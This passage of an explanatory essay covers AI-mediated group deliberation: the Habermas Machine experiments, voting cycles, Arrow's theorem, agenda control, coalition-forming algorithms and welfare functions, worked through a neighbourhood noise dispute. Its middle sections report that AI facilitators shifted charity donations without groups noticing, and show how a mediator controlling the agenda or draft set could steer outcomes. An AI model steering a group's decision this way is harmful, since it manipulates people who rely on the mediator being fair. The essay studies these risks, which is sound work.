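If we add the second soundproofing draft to this election, right next to the first in everyone's ranking, it gets the same results against the other two drafts as the first does. The chains keep their strengths, and one of the two soundproofing drafts wins. Schulze proves that this property, called independence of clones, holds in general. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) counts the method among very few that have both this property and monotonicity, which means that moving a winning draft up in someone's ranking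 can't make it lose.

The protection covers only near-copies. *Split Cycle* (2020) shows that the Schulze method is not immune to spoilers, so adding a losing draft with different content can still change which of the others wins. The model that writes the drafts therefore has some influence over the result, even if the election treats all voters equally.

### How the statements compared with human ones

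To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received instructions and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the human and one from the AI, with no round of critiques. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

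That is a modest lead over amateurs. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Still, participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly even after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people from outside the discussions rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

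The critiques made a larger difference. In three further samples, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To check whether they simply valued it more because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after controlling for length, so the content of the critiques evidently mattered.

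### Whether people changed their minds

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side. If four of the five favour late opening and one opposes it, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about 9, 9 and 6 points in the three main samples. The share of groups in which everyone was on the same side grew from 23% to 39% in the first sample, with similar shifts in the other two.

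No such change occurred among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, which suggests that the statements helped people converge. But an AI may not have to write them, since in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's.

The comparison also leaves out conversation, because people in the control group could read one another's opinions but not discuss them. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a discussion and then talked to one another. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank in all three conditions, by 0.56 on the study's scale when an AI had guided people's preparation and by 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two. Ordinary conversation may therefore produce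 some of the convergence that the Habermas Machine produced.

Users of the Habermas Machine reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought.

### The weight of the minority

A system that seeks endorsement could simply write what the majority thinks. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They treated these numbers as coordinates and, for each question, drew a line from a sentence disagreeing with the proposal to one agreeing with it. They then located every opinion and group statement along the line and calculated how much weight each statement gave to each side's opinions.

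On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. According to Tessler and colleagues, this happens because the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision then incorporates those objections. In the venue case, a lone neighbour who works night shifts would have slightly more influence on the second statement than her share of the group alone would give her.

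The measure is rough, since people's positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in their stated views. Readers moved towards the majority even though the texts gave more weight to the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in only 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups shifted because they had seen more statements on the majority's side, and the reason remains unclear.

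### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony.

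Agreement within the groups again rose. Because every group discussed the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the minimum wage, net zero emissions and national pride, and views on Brexit did not change.

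Such shifts could come from good deliberation or, since all the groups used the same model, from a political slant in that model. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that had seen more statements on the "agree" side also moved further towards agreement, and found no significant relationship (p = .15). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check used the same rough measure of a text's position.

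### What the experiments left out

No group had more than five people giving opinions, and at that size a human mediator can still compete with an AI. Tessler and colleagues proposed reaching a thousand people by merging the statements of small groups, but did not test this. They warn that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce short, bland statements.

The statements also had no effect on anyone's rent, sleep or income, so participants had little reason to misstate their views, whereas a neighbour who expects compensation has a good reason to. The system did not check facts either, so if all five people wrongly believed that soundproofing would cost a million, the statement could repeat the mistake.

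Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later experiment with real money tested an AI that facilitates a live chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the real payout. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised and one with an AI that mainly asked questions.

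Neither AI significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, most often because they felt it included everyone. But messages were spread just as unevenly among members as before, and people wrote slightly fewer (14 per discussion instead of 15).

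The facilitators also affected where the money went. Compared with discussions without AI, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suspect from the transcripts that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures need confirmation. But a similar shift in who pays for soundproofing would matter to a venue owner, and the group might not notice it.

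The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science*. According to the summary in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants who misunderstand design choices like the ranking method may see the system as more objective than it is, and trust it for that reason.

### Building fairness in word by word

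The Habermas Machine writes 16 drafts before it holds its election, so even a perfectly fair vote won't help the night-shift worker if none of the drafts mentions her problem. Its designers made sure no two drafts were identical, but did nothing else to make them varied.

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to make a statement fair as it is written. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their method, first released in 2025, each member of the group has a model instructed to write from that person's point of view. At every step, each model estimates how likely its member would be to continue the sentence in a particular way. Multiplying a member's probabilities along a whole statement gives that member's score for it.

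The illustration has two people, one who favours solar power and one who favours nuclear. For simplicity, it treats whole phrases as single steps.

| "We should …" | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy, with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
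| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The method takes each statement's lower score and picks the statement for which that score is highest, which here is the first. This makes the result as acceptable as possible to whoever likes it least.

An AI mediator can't score every possible statement, because even two options at each of 50 steps would produce about a quadrillion. Choosing the most agreeable word at each step is quick but tends to produce vague hedging. Blair and Larson get better results from beam search, which keeps only the four most promising unfinished statements at each step.

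They can prove a fairness guarantee only for a different version, which draws a statement by lottery, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of the members' average scores. Under this guarantee, if a third of the group broke away and controlled a third of the probability, they couldn't use it to make any of themselves better off without making another of them worse off. There is no such proof for a single statement, which is what most groups want.

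Blair and Larson tested the single-statement version on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured how unexpected each statement was to the model standing in for each member, and took the worst result in the group. The measure, called perplexity, is

exp(−average log probability per token)

A value of 3 means that the model gave each token a probability of about one in three, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.9. The original Habermas Machine averaged 15.7, and a version that used the same newer model as beam search averaged 9.7.

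These numbers probably overstate the advantage. Beam search directly optimized for low perplexity, which the test then measured, while the original Habermas Machine's text came from a different model, which may by itself have raised its perplexity. Nor did anyone rate the statements. Blair and Larson did check the general approach against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, and found a positive but "still somewhat low" correlation.

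*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate in people's place, on the grounds that the Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time but still requires participants to read, write and come back.

### What counts as common ground

The Habermas Machine measures common ground first by prediction and then by people's ratings. The smaller model estimates which draft each member will rank highest, and the members then report how far they agree with the resulting statement. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, even if they don't share all of its views. They see common ground as shared information that a group can use when it considers proposals later.

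A statement that everyone endorses can still leave much of a dispute unresolved. Suppose the owner and all four neighbours endorse the statement "Late opening is acceptable if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect residents' sleep." The owner may be thinking of thicker curtains and the night-shift worker of a soundproof wall, yet each can honestly give the statement the top rating. A system that selects the statement with the highest endorsement may even favour vague wording, because a precise sentence about who pays for the wall would lose somebody's support.

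According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, optimising text for agreement removes the friction through which people come to understand one another's values. Even people who are happy to seek agreement this way would need more than a statement to end the dispute. They would have to settle the closing time, the amount of money, the deadline for the work and what happens if the owner doesn't do it. Blair and Larson recommend that, for now, groups treat their system's output as material for further discussion and not as a binding decision.

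An agreed statement could still make the next step easier. If the five learn that none of them objects to music as such, they can stop arguing about whether the venue belongs in the street. They would then have to choose between early closing, soundproofing and compensation, probably by a vote if they still disagreed.

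## Why majority votes may not settle on one outcome

A vote works well with two proposals, because one gets more votes or they tie. With three, such as early closing (E), soundproofing (S) and compensation (C), each can lose to one of the others, as the three drafts did in the vote among nine people.

### A majority cycle

Suppose the neighbours form three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
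|---|---|---|---|
| Light sleepers | E | S | C |
| Music fans | S | C | E |
| Cash-seekers | C | E | S |

The light sleepers want quiet, and money wouldn't help them sleep. The music fans want the venue open late on any terms, preferably with soundproofing. The cash-seekers want the money, but without it they prefer early closing because they doubt that soundproofing works.

Two-thirds of the neighbours prefer E to S, two-thirds prefer S to C, and two-thirds prefer C to E. Whichever proposal the town adopts, two-thirds would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Although each neighbour's ranking is consistent, there is no Condorcet winner, a proposal that beats each of the others head to head.

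The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to resolve cycles, produces a three-way tie in this case because all three wins are equally large. If a mediator instead holds a vote between two proposals and then a second vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. If the voting starts with E against S, E wins and then loses to C. If it starts with S against C, E wins in the end, and if it starts with C against E, S does.

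### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists behind the expected externality mechanism, had shown decades earlier that a cleverer procedure can't remove every problem of this kind. He studied social choice rules, fixed procedures that turn individual preferences into a collective choice. The rules in his theorem take everyone's ranking and produce a collective ranking, and he wanted them to meet five conditions:

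- Any rankings: the rule has to handle every possible combination of rankings. An AI mediator could not reject the cash-seekers' ranking as unreasonable.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers S to C, the collective ranking puts S above C. The mediator could not overrule a preference that everyone shares, even if it predicted a better result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of E and S depends only on how each person ranks those two. The mediator could not tip the balance between them by adding or dropping C.
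- No dictator: there is no person whose preferences always prevail. The mediator could not simply follow the owner, who may be paying for it.
- A consistent ranking: if E is above S and S is above C, then E is above C. The mediator could always name a best proposal, or several that tie for best.

Arrow proved that with three or more proposals and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule meets all five.

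The three groups of neighbours help to explain why. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking follows it whenever its members agree about two proposals. Because of unanimity, all the people together are decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts. One part ranks the proposals like the light sleepers (E, S, C), the other like the music fans (S, C, E), and anyone outside the group like the cash-seekers (C, E, S). Both parts prefer S to C, so S must come above C in the collective ranking. That leaves two possibilities for E:

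- If E comes above C, the light sleepers have prevailed against everyone else.
- If it doesn't, E comes below S, and the music fans have prevailed against everyone else.

Because of independence, the part that prevailed would do so no matter how people ranked the third proposal, and a further step in the proof shows that it would prevail on every pair of proposals. So whenever a decisive group is split, one part is decisive on its own. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

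Common voting rules avoid this mostly by violating independence. Counting first choices, the Schulze method, ranked-choice voting with eliminations and the Borda count all violate it. The Borda count gives a proposal one point for each proposal below it on each ballot. Suppose 55 of 100 neighbours rank E, S, C and 45 rank S, C, E. S wins with 145 points, against 110 for E and 45 for C. But if the mediator leaves C off the ballot, E beats S by 55 to 45. Majority votes between pairs satisfy independence, but they can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking.

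The theorem also applies to an AI mediator that holds no formal vote, because a model that always turns the same rankings into the same collective ranking is also a rule. Training may even build a known voting rule into the model. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, links the Borda count to direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under idealised assumptions, the trained model favours answers with high Borda scores. How it ranks two drafts could therefore depend on which other drafts people saw during training.

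### Whether a larger group helps

If all rankings are equally likely, adding people makes a cycle slightly more likely. With three people and three proposals, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. The table shows the chance of having no Condorcet winner in larger cases, using figures compiled in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020).

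| Proposals | 3 people | 15 people | Unlimited number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 23.5% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 34.6% | 36.9% |

The chance that majority votes won't settle on one outcome depends much more on the number of proposals than on the number of people. With ten proposals and an unlimited number of people, the chance is 49%.

People do not rank proposals at random, however. If their rankings cluster even slightly around one shared order, the proposal at the top of that order becomes almost certain to beat all the others as the group grows, as Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. A large group amplifies a weak common leaning, but it would also amplify a cyclic one. If the town consists of light sleepers, music fans and cash-seekers in equal numbers, polling more of them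 only makes the cycle more certain.

Cycles are rare in political elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries to reconstruct how voters ranked the parties or candidates. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they corrected for under-represented groups of voters. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined actual ballots and found that only 2 of 538 American elections, 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones and none of 328 Australian ones lacked a Condorcet winner. One of the American cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

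The likely reason is that voters judge parties largely by how close they are to the voter's own position on a left–right scale. For three options to form a cycle, each must be some voters' last choice, and few people rank a centrist party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, the winning margins among three parties were tiny, yet fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist D66 last. Barbaro and Kurella found that only about 5% held the ranking that could most easily have turned these results into a cycle.

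Not every group that uses an AI mediator can expect the same stability. Todd and Volić also analysed 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found that 26% had no Condorcet winner, though some of these may have been ties because the polls were small. The polls with a winner had an average of 33 voters and nine options. A vote among a street's residents on nine drafts about noise is more like these polls than like a national election, and no party system has arranged the options from left to right.

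### When the mediator can always write another proposal

An AI can write a new compromise whenever someone objects to the last one, so the list of options can keep growing, unlike the fixed list on a ballot paper. If people rank the options at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote) falls towards zero as the list grows. The rate in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) implies that, with five people and an already long list, multiplying the number of options by eight cuts the chance to about a quarter of what it was. With more realistic preferences, the chance falls more slowly, but it still falls. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations in which 15 voters preferred options close to their own positions. They had a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% of the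 time with 50.

The theory is even less encouraging when proposals can vary continuously along several dimensions, such as the closing time, the volume of the bass and the payment to each street. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, proved that majority rule almost never has a stable outcome when there are two or more dimensions and an odd number of voters, or three or more dimensions and an even number. The threshold is the same for a million voters as for ten. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that the resulting cycles generally cover almost the entire range of possible outcomes. A series of majority votes can therefore lead from almost any proposal to almost any other, including one that is worse for everybody.

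Suppose the neighbours live on three equally large streets, and late opening makes each household lose sleep worth 20 a month. The owner decides which proposals come to a vote. Each proposal sets a monthly payment per household on North, Middle and South Street, and people vote for whichever option leaves them better off at that moment.

| Vote | New proposal | North's net gain | Middle's net gain | South's net gain | Streets in favour |
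|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Early closing | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | Open late, pay 30, 30, 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All three |
| 2 | Open late, pay 35, 35, 0 | 15 | 15 | −20 | North, Middle |
| 3 | Open late, pay 40, 0, 5 | 20 | −20 | −15 | North, South |
| 4 | Open late, pay 0, 5, 10 | −20 | −15 | −10 | Middle, South |

Each proposal passes with at least two-thirds support, but by the end every household is worse off than with early closing, and the owner pays 15 for every three households instead of 90. In a fifth vote, the households would unanimously choose early closing over the last proposal, completing the cycle, but an owner who controls the agenda would not hold that vote.

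Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why real agenda setters have less power than this. That much power would require a setter who knows everyone's preferences, voters who vote sincerely and notice tiny differences between proposals, and no limit on the number of votes.

An AI mediator weakens some of these protections. After interviewing all the neighbours, it would know a lot about their preferences, and it could write an unlimited number of proposals. The neighbours' patience would still be limited, unless software voted on their behalf.

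People's preferences can themselves limit how far votes move the outcome. Suppose that only closing time and volume matter, and that each person prefers proposals closer to their ideal combination. If we mark these ideals on a map, a median line has no more than half of them on either side. A proposal is unbeatable if every median line passes through it. The lines usually don't all meet at one point, but they may come close. Feld and colleagues measure how close they come using the smallest circle that touches all of them, which they call the yolk. One vote can move the outcome at most two radii further from the circle's centre. If an agenda setter's goal is 20 radii from the centre, getting there from the centre takes at least ten votes. When opinion is spread evenly around a middle position, the yolk is small and majorities tend to pull outcomes back towards the middle. Splitting money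 is different, because there is always a proposal that takes from one street and gives to the other two.

Another protection is a rule, common in English-speaking parliaments, that the final vote must be between the remaining proposal and the status quo. The owner could not then end with the fourth proposal. But they could offer 21 a month to households on North and Middle Street and nothing to South Street. This would beat early closing by two to one and cost 42 for every three households, whereas satisfying all three streets would cost more than 60.

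### Preferences that line up

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes are stable if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose five households would ideally have the venue close at 10 pm, 11 pm, midnight, 1 am and 3 am. Midnight beats any earlier time because the three households with the latest ideals prefer it, and it beats any later time because the three with the earliest ideals prefer it. The median ideal always wins, however many people vote and however many closing times an AI proposes.

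With three options, preferences are single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's last choice. In the venue's cycle, each proposal is some group's last choice. Suppose a sound engineer convinces the cash-seekers that soundproofing works, and they now rank C, S, E. Everyone's favourite stays the same, but no group ranks S last any more, and S beats both E and C with two-thirds of the vote.

Discussion seems to have this effect to some extent. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested it in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced information, discusses the issue and answers again. For each poll, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single common line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, even though people did not generally agree more about what to do.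 The increase was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

That is encouraging for mediation, because it suggests that discussion can make a vote more stable without producing agreement. But the effect was smaller on prominent issues, so discussion may help less in a dispute that has divided a street for years. Discussion can also add dimensions to a dispute. If neighbours who start with noise go on to talk about parking, litter and late buses, their preferences may no longer fit on one line.

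A town could respond by voting on each issue separately, so that each vote has its own median. This works best if people's views on one issue don't depend on the others. But many of the venue's neighbours would accept a 2 am closing time only with soundproofing.

### Requiring more than a bare majority

A different way to prevent cycles is to change the status quo only if a large majority wants to. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that 64% can be enough. If proposals vary in *d* dimensions, some proposal is unbeatable as long as a rival needs more than this share of the vote:

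1 − (*d* / (*d* + 1))^*d*

The majority needed to replace a proposal is 50% when proposals vary along one dimension, 56% for two and 58% for three, and it never exceeds 63.2%. At this threshold, no alternative can beat the proposal at the average of everyone's ideals.

This result assumes that people prefer proposals closer to their ideal, and that those ideals are spread out without forming separate camps. More precisely, the density of ideals must be concave, meaning that the density halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. The three groups at the venue are separate camps, and each proposal there loses to another by 67% to 33%, so a 64% rule would not stop the cycle. With ten proposals and ten camps arranged in the same way, each proposal would lose to another by 90% to 10%.

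Caplin and Nalebuff also assume that opinions are spread smoothly across the population, which is realistic only if there are many people for each dimension. McKelvey and Schofield show in *Structural Instability of the Core* that when a rule requires *q* of *n* votes, stable outcomes almost never exist once there are about 2*q* − *n* + 1 dimensions. For 640 votes out of 1,000, that is 281 dimensions. Describing closing times takes fewer than that, but AI systems often represent the meaning of a text with more than 281 numbers.

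A high threshold also favours whoever likes the status quo. Under a 64% rule, 37% of the neighbours could block a change to the venue's closing time, whether it now closes early or late.

### An AI that writes compromises until a majority agrees

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, describe an algorithm for writing a text that a majority supports. It avoids cycles by comparing each text only with the status quo:

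1. Each person states their ideal text in one sentence and starts as a coalition of one.
2. A model converts every sentence into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two sentences.
3. The AI mediator selects a coalition at random, with odds that can depend on how far it is from the centre of opinion, and pairs it with the nearest other coalition.
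4. A language model writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts. The mediator proposes the one closest to their average, giving more weight to the larger coalition.
5. Members of the two coalitions who prefer the proposal to the status quo form a new coalition around it, and the others stay where they are.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until one coalition contains a majority.

Briman and colleagues tested this with 10 to 1,000 simulated people, whose ideal sentences about global warming came from GPT-3.5. The number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of people. The best way of writing proposals needed about five rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one sentence per round and 42 when it wrote a random sentence. But some runs had no majority after 10,000 rounds. This happened when people accepted only texts closer to their ideal than the status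 quo, and could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved the new text.

An online version, the *Coalition Formation Demo*, comes with a guarantee that everyone in the winning coalition "genuinely prefers" the result to the status quo. This is true by design for simulated people who vote strictly by distance. It does not hold in the runs where Briman and colleagues let them sometimes accept a text further from their ideal than the status quo. For real neighbours, the distances between texts would also have to reflect what they care about. Models that turn text into numbers can place "the venue may open late" close to "the venue may not open late", because the sentences share nearly all their words. Letting the neighbours vote on each text themselves would be safer.

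The guarantee also leaves open whether another text would have had more support. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), whose theory the algorithm extends, sets a higher standard, which is to find a proposal that the most people prefer to the status quo. At least one always exists, because proposals can be ranked by their number of supporters. In the paper's model, coalitions that keep growing by compromising two at a time will find one, provided that every point between their positions is available as a proposal. If proposals are instead packages of yes-or-no decisions, compromises between two coalitions can get stuck. With *d* such decisions, at least *d* coalitions may have to compromise at once.

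The algorithm stops at the first majority, so the outcome depends heavily on the order of proposals. At the venue, all three streets support paying every household 30 over early closing. But if the mediator starts with North and Middle Street, they might settle on 21 each and nothing for South Street, and the process would end. If it starts with Middle and South Street, North Street might get nothing. Either deal could lose a direct vote against another proposal, but the algorithm never holds that vote. In the simulations, a mediator that favoured coalitions far from the centre also ended with texts further from their supporters' ideals.

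Briman and colleagues allow for a higher threshold than a majority, up to full consensus, though this brings back the problem of holdouts. A town could also run the process several times with different orders. If the texts are similar, the order probably didn't matter much. If each run leaves out a different street, the result depends more on the mediator than on the neighbours. Even with repeated runs, a majority vote doesn't reflect that two streets gain 1 per household while the third loses 20.

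## Strength of feeling and the incentive to exaggerate

Suppose 1,000 residents vote on whether the venue may open late, with no soundproofing and no compensation. Six hundred mildly prefer late opening because they might go there once a month, and 400 oppose it because they would lose sleep. Late opening wins 600 to 400, and it would win by the same margin if the 400 only disliked the posters outside, because a vote shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

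A mediator needs numbers to take strength of feeling into account. Suppose late opening is worth 10 a month to each of the 600 and harms each of the 400 by the equivalent of 50. The gains total 6,000 and the losses 20,000, so early closing is better overall even though most people voted against it. Late opening would be better only if the loss were below 15 each.

### Three ways to combine gains

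A mediator could add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the proposal with the highest total, which is the utilitarian approach. An alternative, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is to choose the proposal that is best for whoever ends up worst off. A third option, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, is to multiply everyone's gains over the status quo and choose the proposal with the largest product.

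If each of the 400 lost only 12 from late opening, the sum would favour it by 6,000 to 4,800. The worst-off rule would still reject it, and so would the product, which only makes sense for proposals that leave nobody worse off than the status quo.

The three rules can disagree even when everyone gains. Suppose the owner soundproofs the neighbours' bedrooms. This also keeps out traffic noise, so light sleepers are better off than they would be with early closing. The table shows the gains from three proposals. The geometric mean is the thousandth root of the product of all 1,000 gains, so it ranks proposals in the same order as the product.

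| Proposal | Gain for each of the 600 | Gain for each of the 400 | Average gain | Smallest gain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late closing with cash (C) | 20 | 2 | 12.8 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Late closing with soundproofing (S) | 12 | 9 | 10.8 | 9 | 10.7 |
| S, but late only at weekends | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |

The sum favours cash, the product favours soundproofing every night, and the worst-off rule favours late opening only at weekends. All three rules are special cases of one formula, in which *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain and *n* is the number of people:

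*W* = [(1/*n*) × the sum of all *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At 0 the formula gives the average, near 1 it approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the smallest gain. In the example, cash wins if α is below about 0.46, soundproofing every night wins if it is between about 0.46 and 8, and weekend opening wins if it is above about 8, so whoever sets α for an AI mediator partly decides the dispute.

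The worst-off rule and the product are harder to use in a large group, because almost any proposal will harm someone among a million people. That person can determine the result under the worst-off rule, and their loss rules the proposal out under the product. This brings back the veto that made voluntary agreement difficult.

People seem to find the product intuitive when there are few groups. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans recruited online to pick the "best compromise" from three health-care proposals that affected three equally large groups. One proposal might cut the cost of a doctor's visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Where the two rules disagreed, 54% of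 answers matched the product and 17% the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product, even when the chart showed the sum as an area.

However, the product depends on the starting point from which gains are measured. If we also counted $100 that each group had already saved from an earlier reform, the product would favour the unequal proposal. Participants saw only gains measured from one fixed starting point, so the study doesn't show which starting point they would consider fair. In the venue case, choosing a starting point means deciding whether the neighbours have a right to quiet or the owner has a right to open late.

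### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The figures of 10 and 50 make sense only if everyone's feelings fit on one scale. If residents rate proposals from 0 to 100, one person's 50 may reflect the same strength of feeling as another's 80, and nobody can check this directly. Many economists, following Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, have concluded that comparing people's feelings in this way is meaningless.

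Much depends on whether strength of feeling can be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Arrow's impossibility result can be traced to the exclusion of such comparisons. If they are allowed, both the sum and the worst-off rule meet all of his conditions. The sum requires comparing differences, such as whether a light sleeper loses more than a music fan gains, while the worst-off rule requires comparing levels, meaning who is worse off than whom. The product needs neither comparison, because if all the fans multiplied their figures by ten, every proposal's product would grow by the same factor and the order would not change.

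The economist John Harsanyi defended comparisons between people. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he points out that we make them whenever we wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He supposes that a person's welfare depends on their circumstances *A*ᵢ and on the psychological traits *R*ᵢ that genes, education and experience have given them:

*U*ᵢ = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

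The function *V* represents the laws of human psychology, so it is the same for everyone. We know it only roughly and will often make mistakes, particularly about people whose background differs from ours, but Harsanyi argues that an estimate can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to judge other people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes, though he admits that it may be impossible to judge how much they enjoy very esoteric abstract art. On this view, an arbitrator could be fairly confident that losing a night's sleep is worse than walking to a different bar, but less confident about how much fans of experimental noise music enjoy it.

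Choices between gambles can reveal how strongly a single person feels. If a resident prefers soundproofing for certain to a coin toss between early closing and cash, soundproofing is more than halfway up their scale from the worse of those two outcomes to the better. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi used utilities measured this way to argue that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The usual objection, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses, is that these utilities may reflect how people feel about risk rather than their well-being. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that neither Harsanyi's model nor several newer ones make it possible to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

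One proposed solution scores everyone's preferences on the same range, from 0 for their least preferred outcome to 1 for their favourite. If the only options are early and late closing, the mildest music fan and the most desperate light sleeper get the same weight, and late closing again wins by 600 to 400. A more promising approach for the venue is to compare observable effects, such as decibels in the bedroom or hours of sleep lost. This leaves out much of what people care about, but it is easier to check.

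### A model trained on different welfare functions

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a forerunner of the Habermas Machine in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. In groups of four or five, 3,211 people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system drafted statements and predicted each member's reaction, much as the Habermas Machine does, but it kept the draft with the highest group welfare, which combined the strength of members' predicted agreement and not just their rankings. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that one person's score meant the same as another's.

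Participants rated the best statement above the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, all members agreed at least somewhat with the same statement in 41% of cases. But when Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions, including the average, the product and the worst-off rule, they found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or that of the least satisfied member.

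They suggest that statements with a high average already appealed to both the majority and the minority. The rules may also rarely have very different drafts to choose between, because all 16 come from the same few opinions. When Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the product to three real data sets, the two rules gave different recommendations in 0.7% to 15% of cases. Neither explanation would apply to compensation, where the choice of welfare function could determine which street gets the money.

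Bakker and colleagues also left some people's opinions out without telling them. Those people agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. What people write therefore affects the statements they get, which gives them a reason to choose their words strategically.

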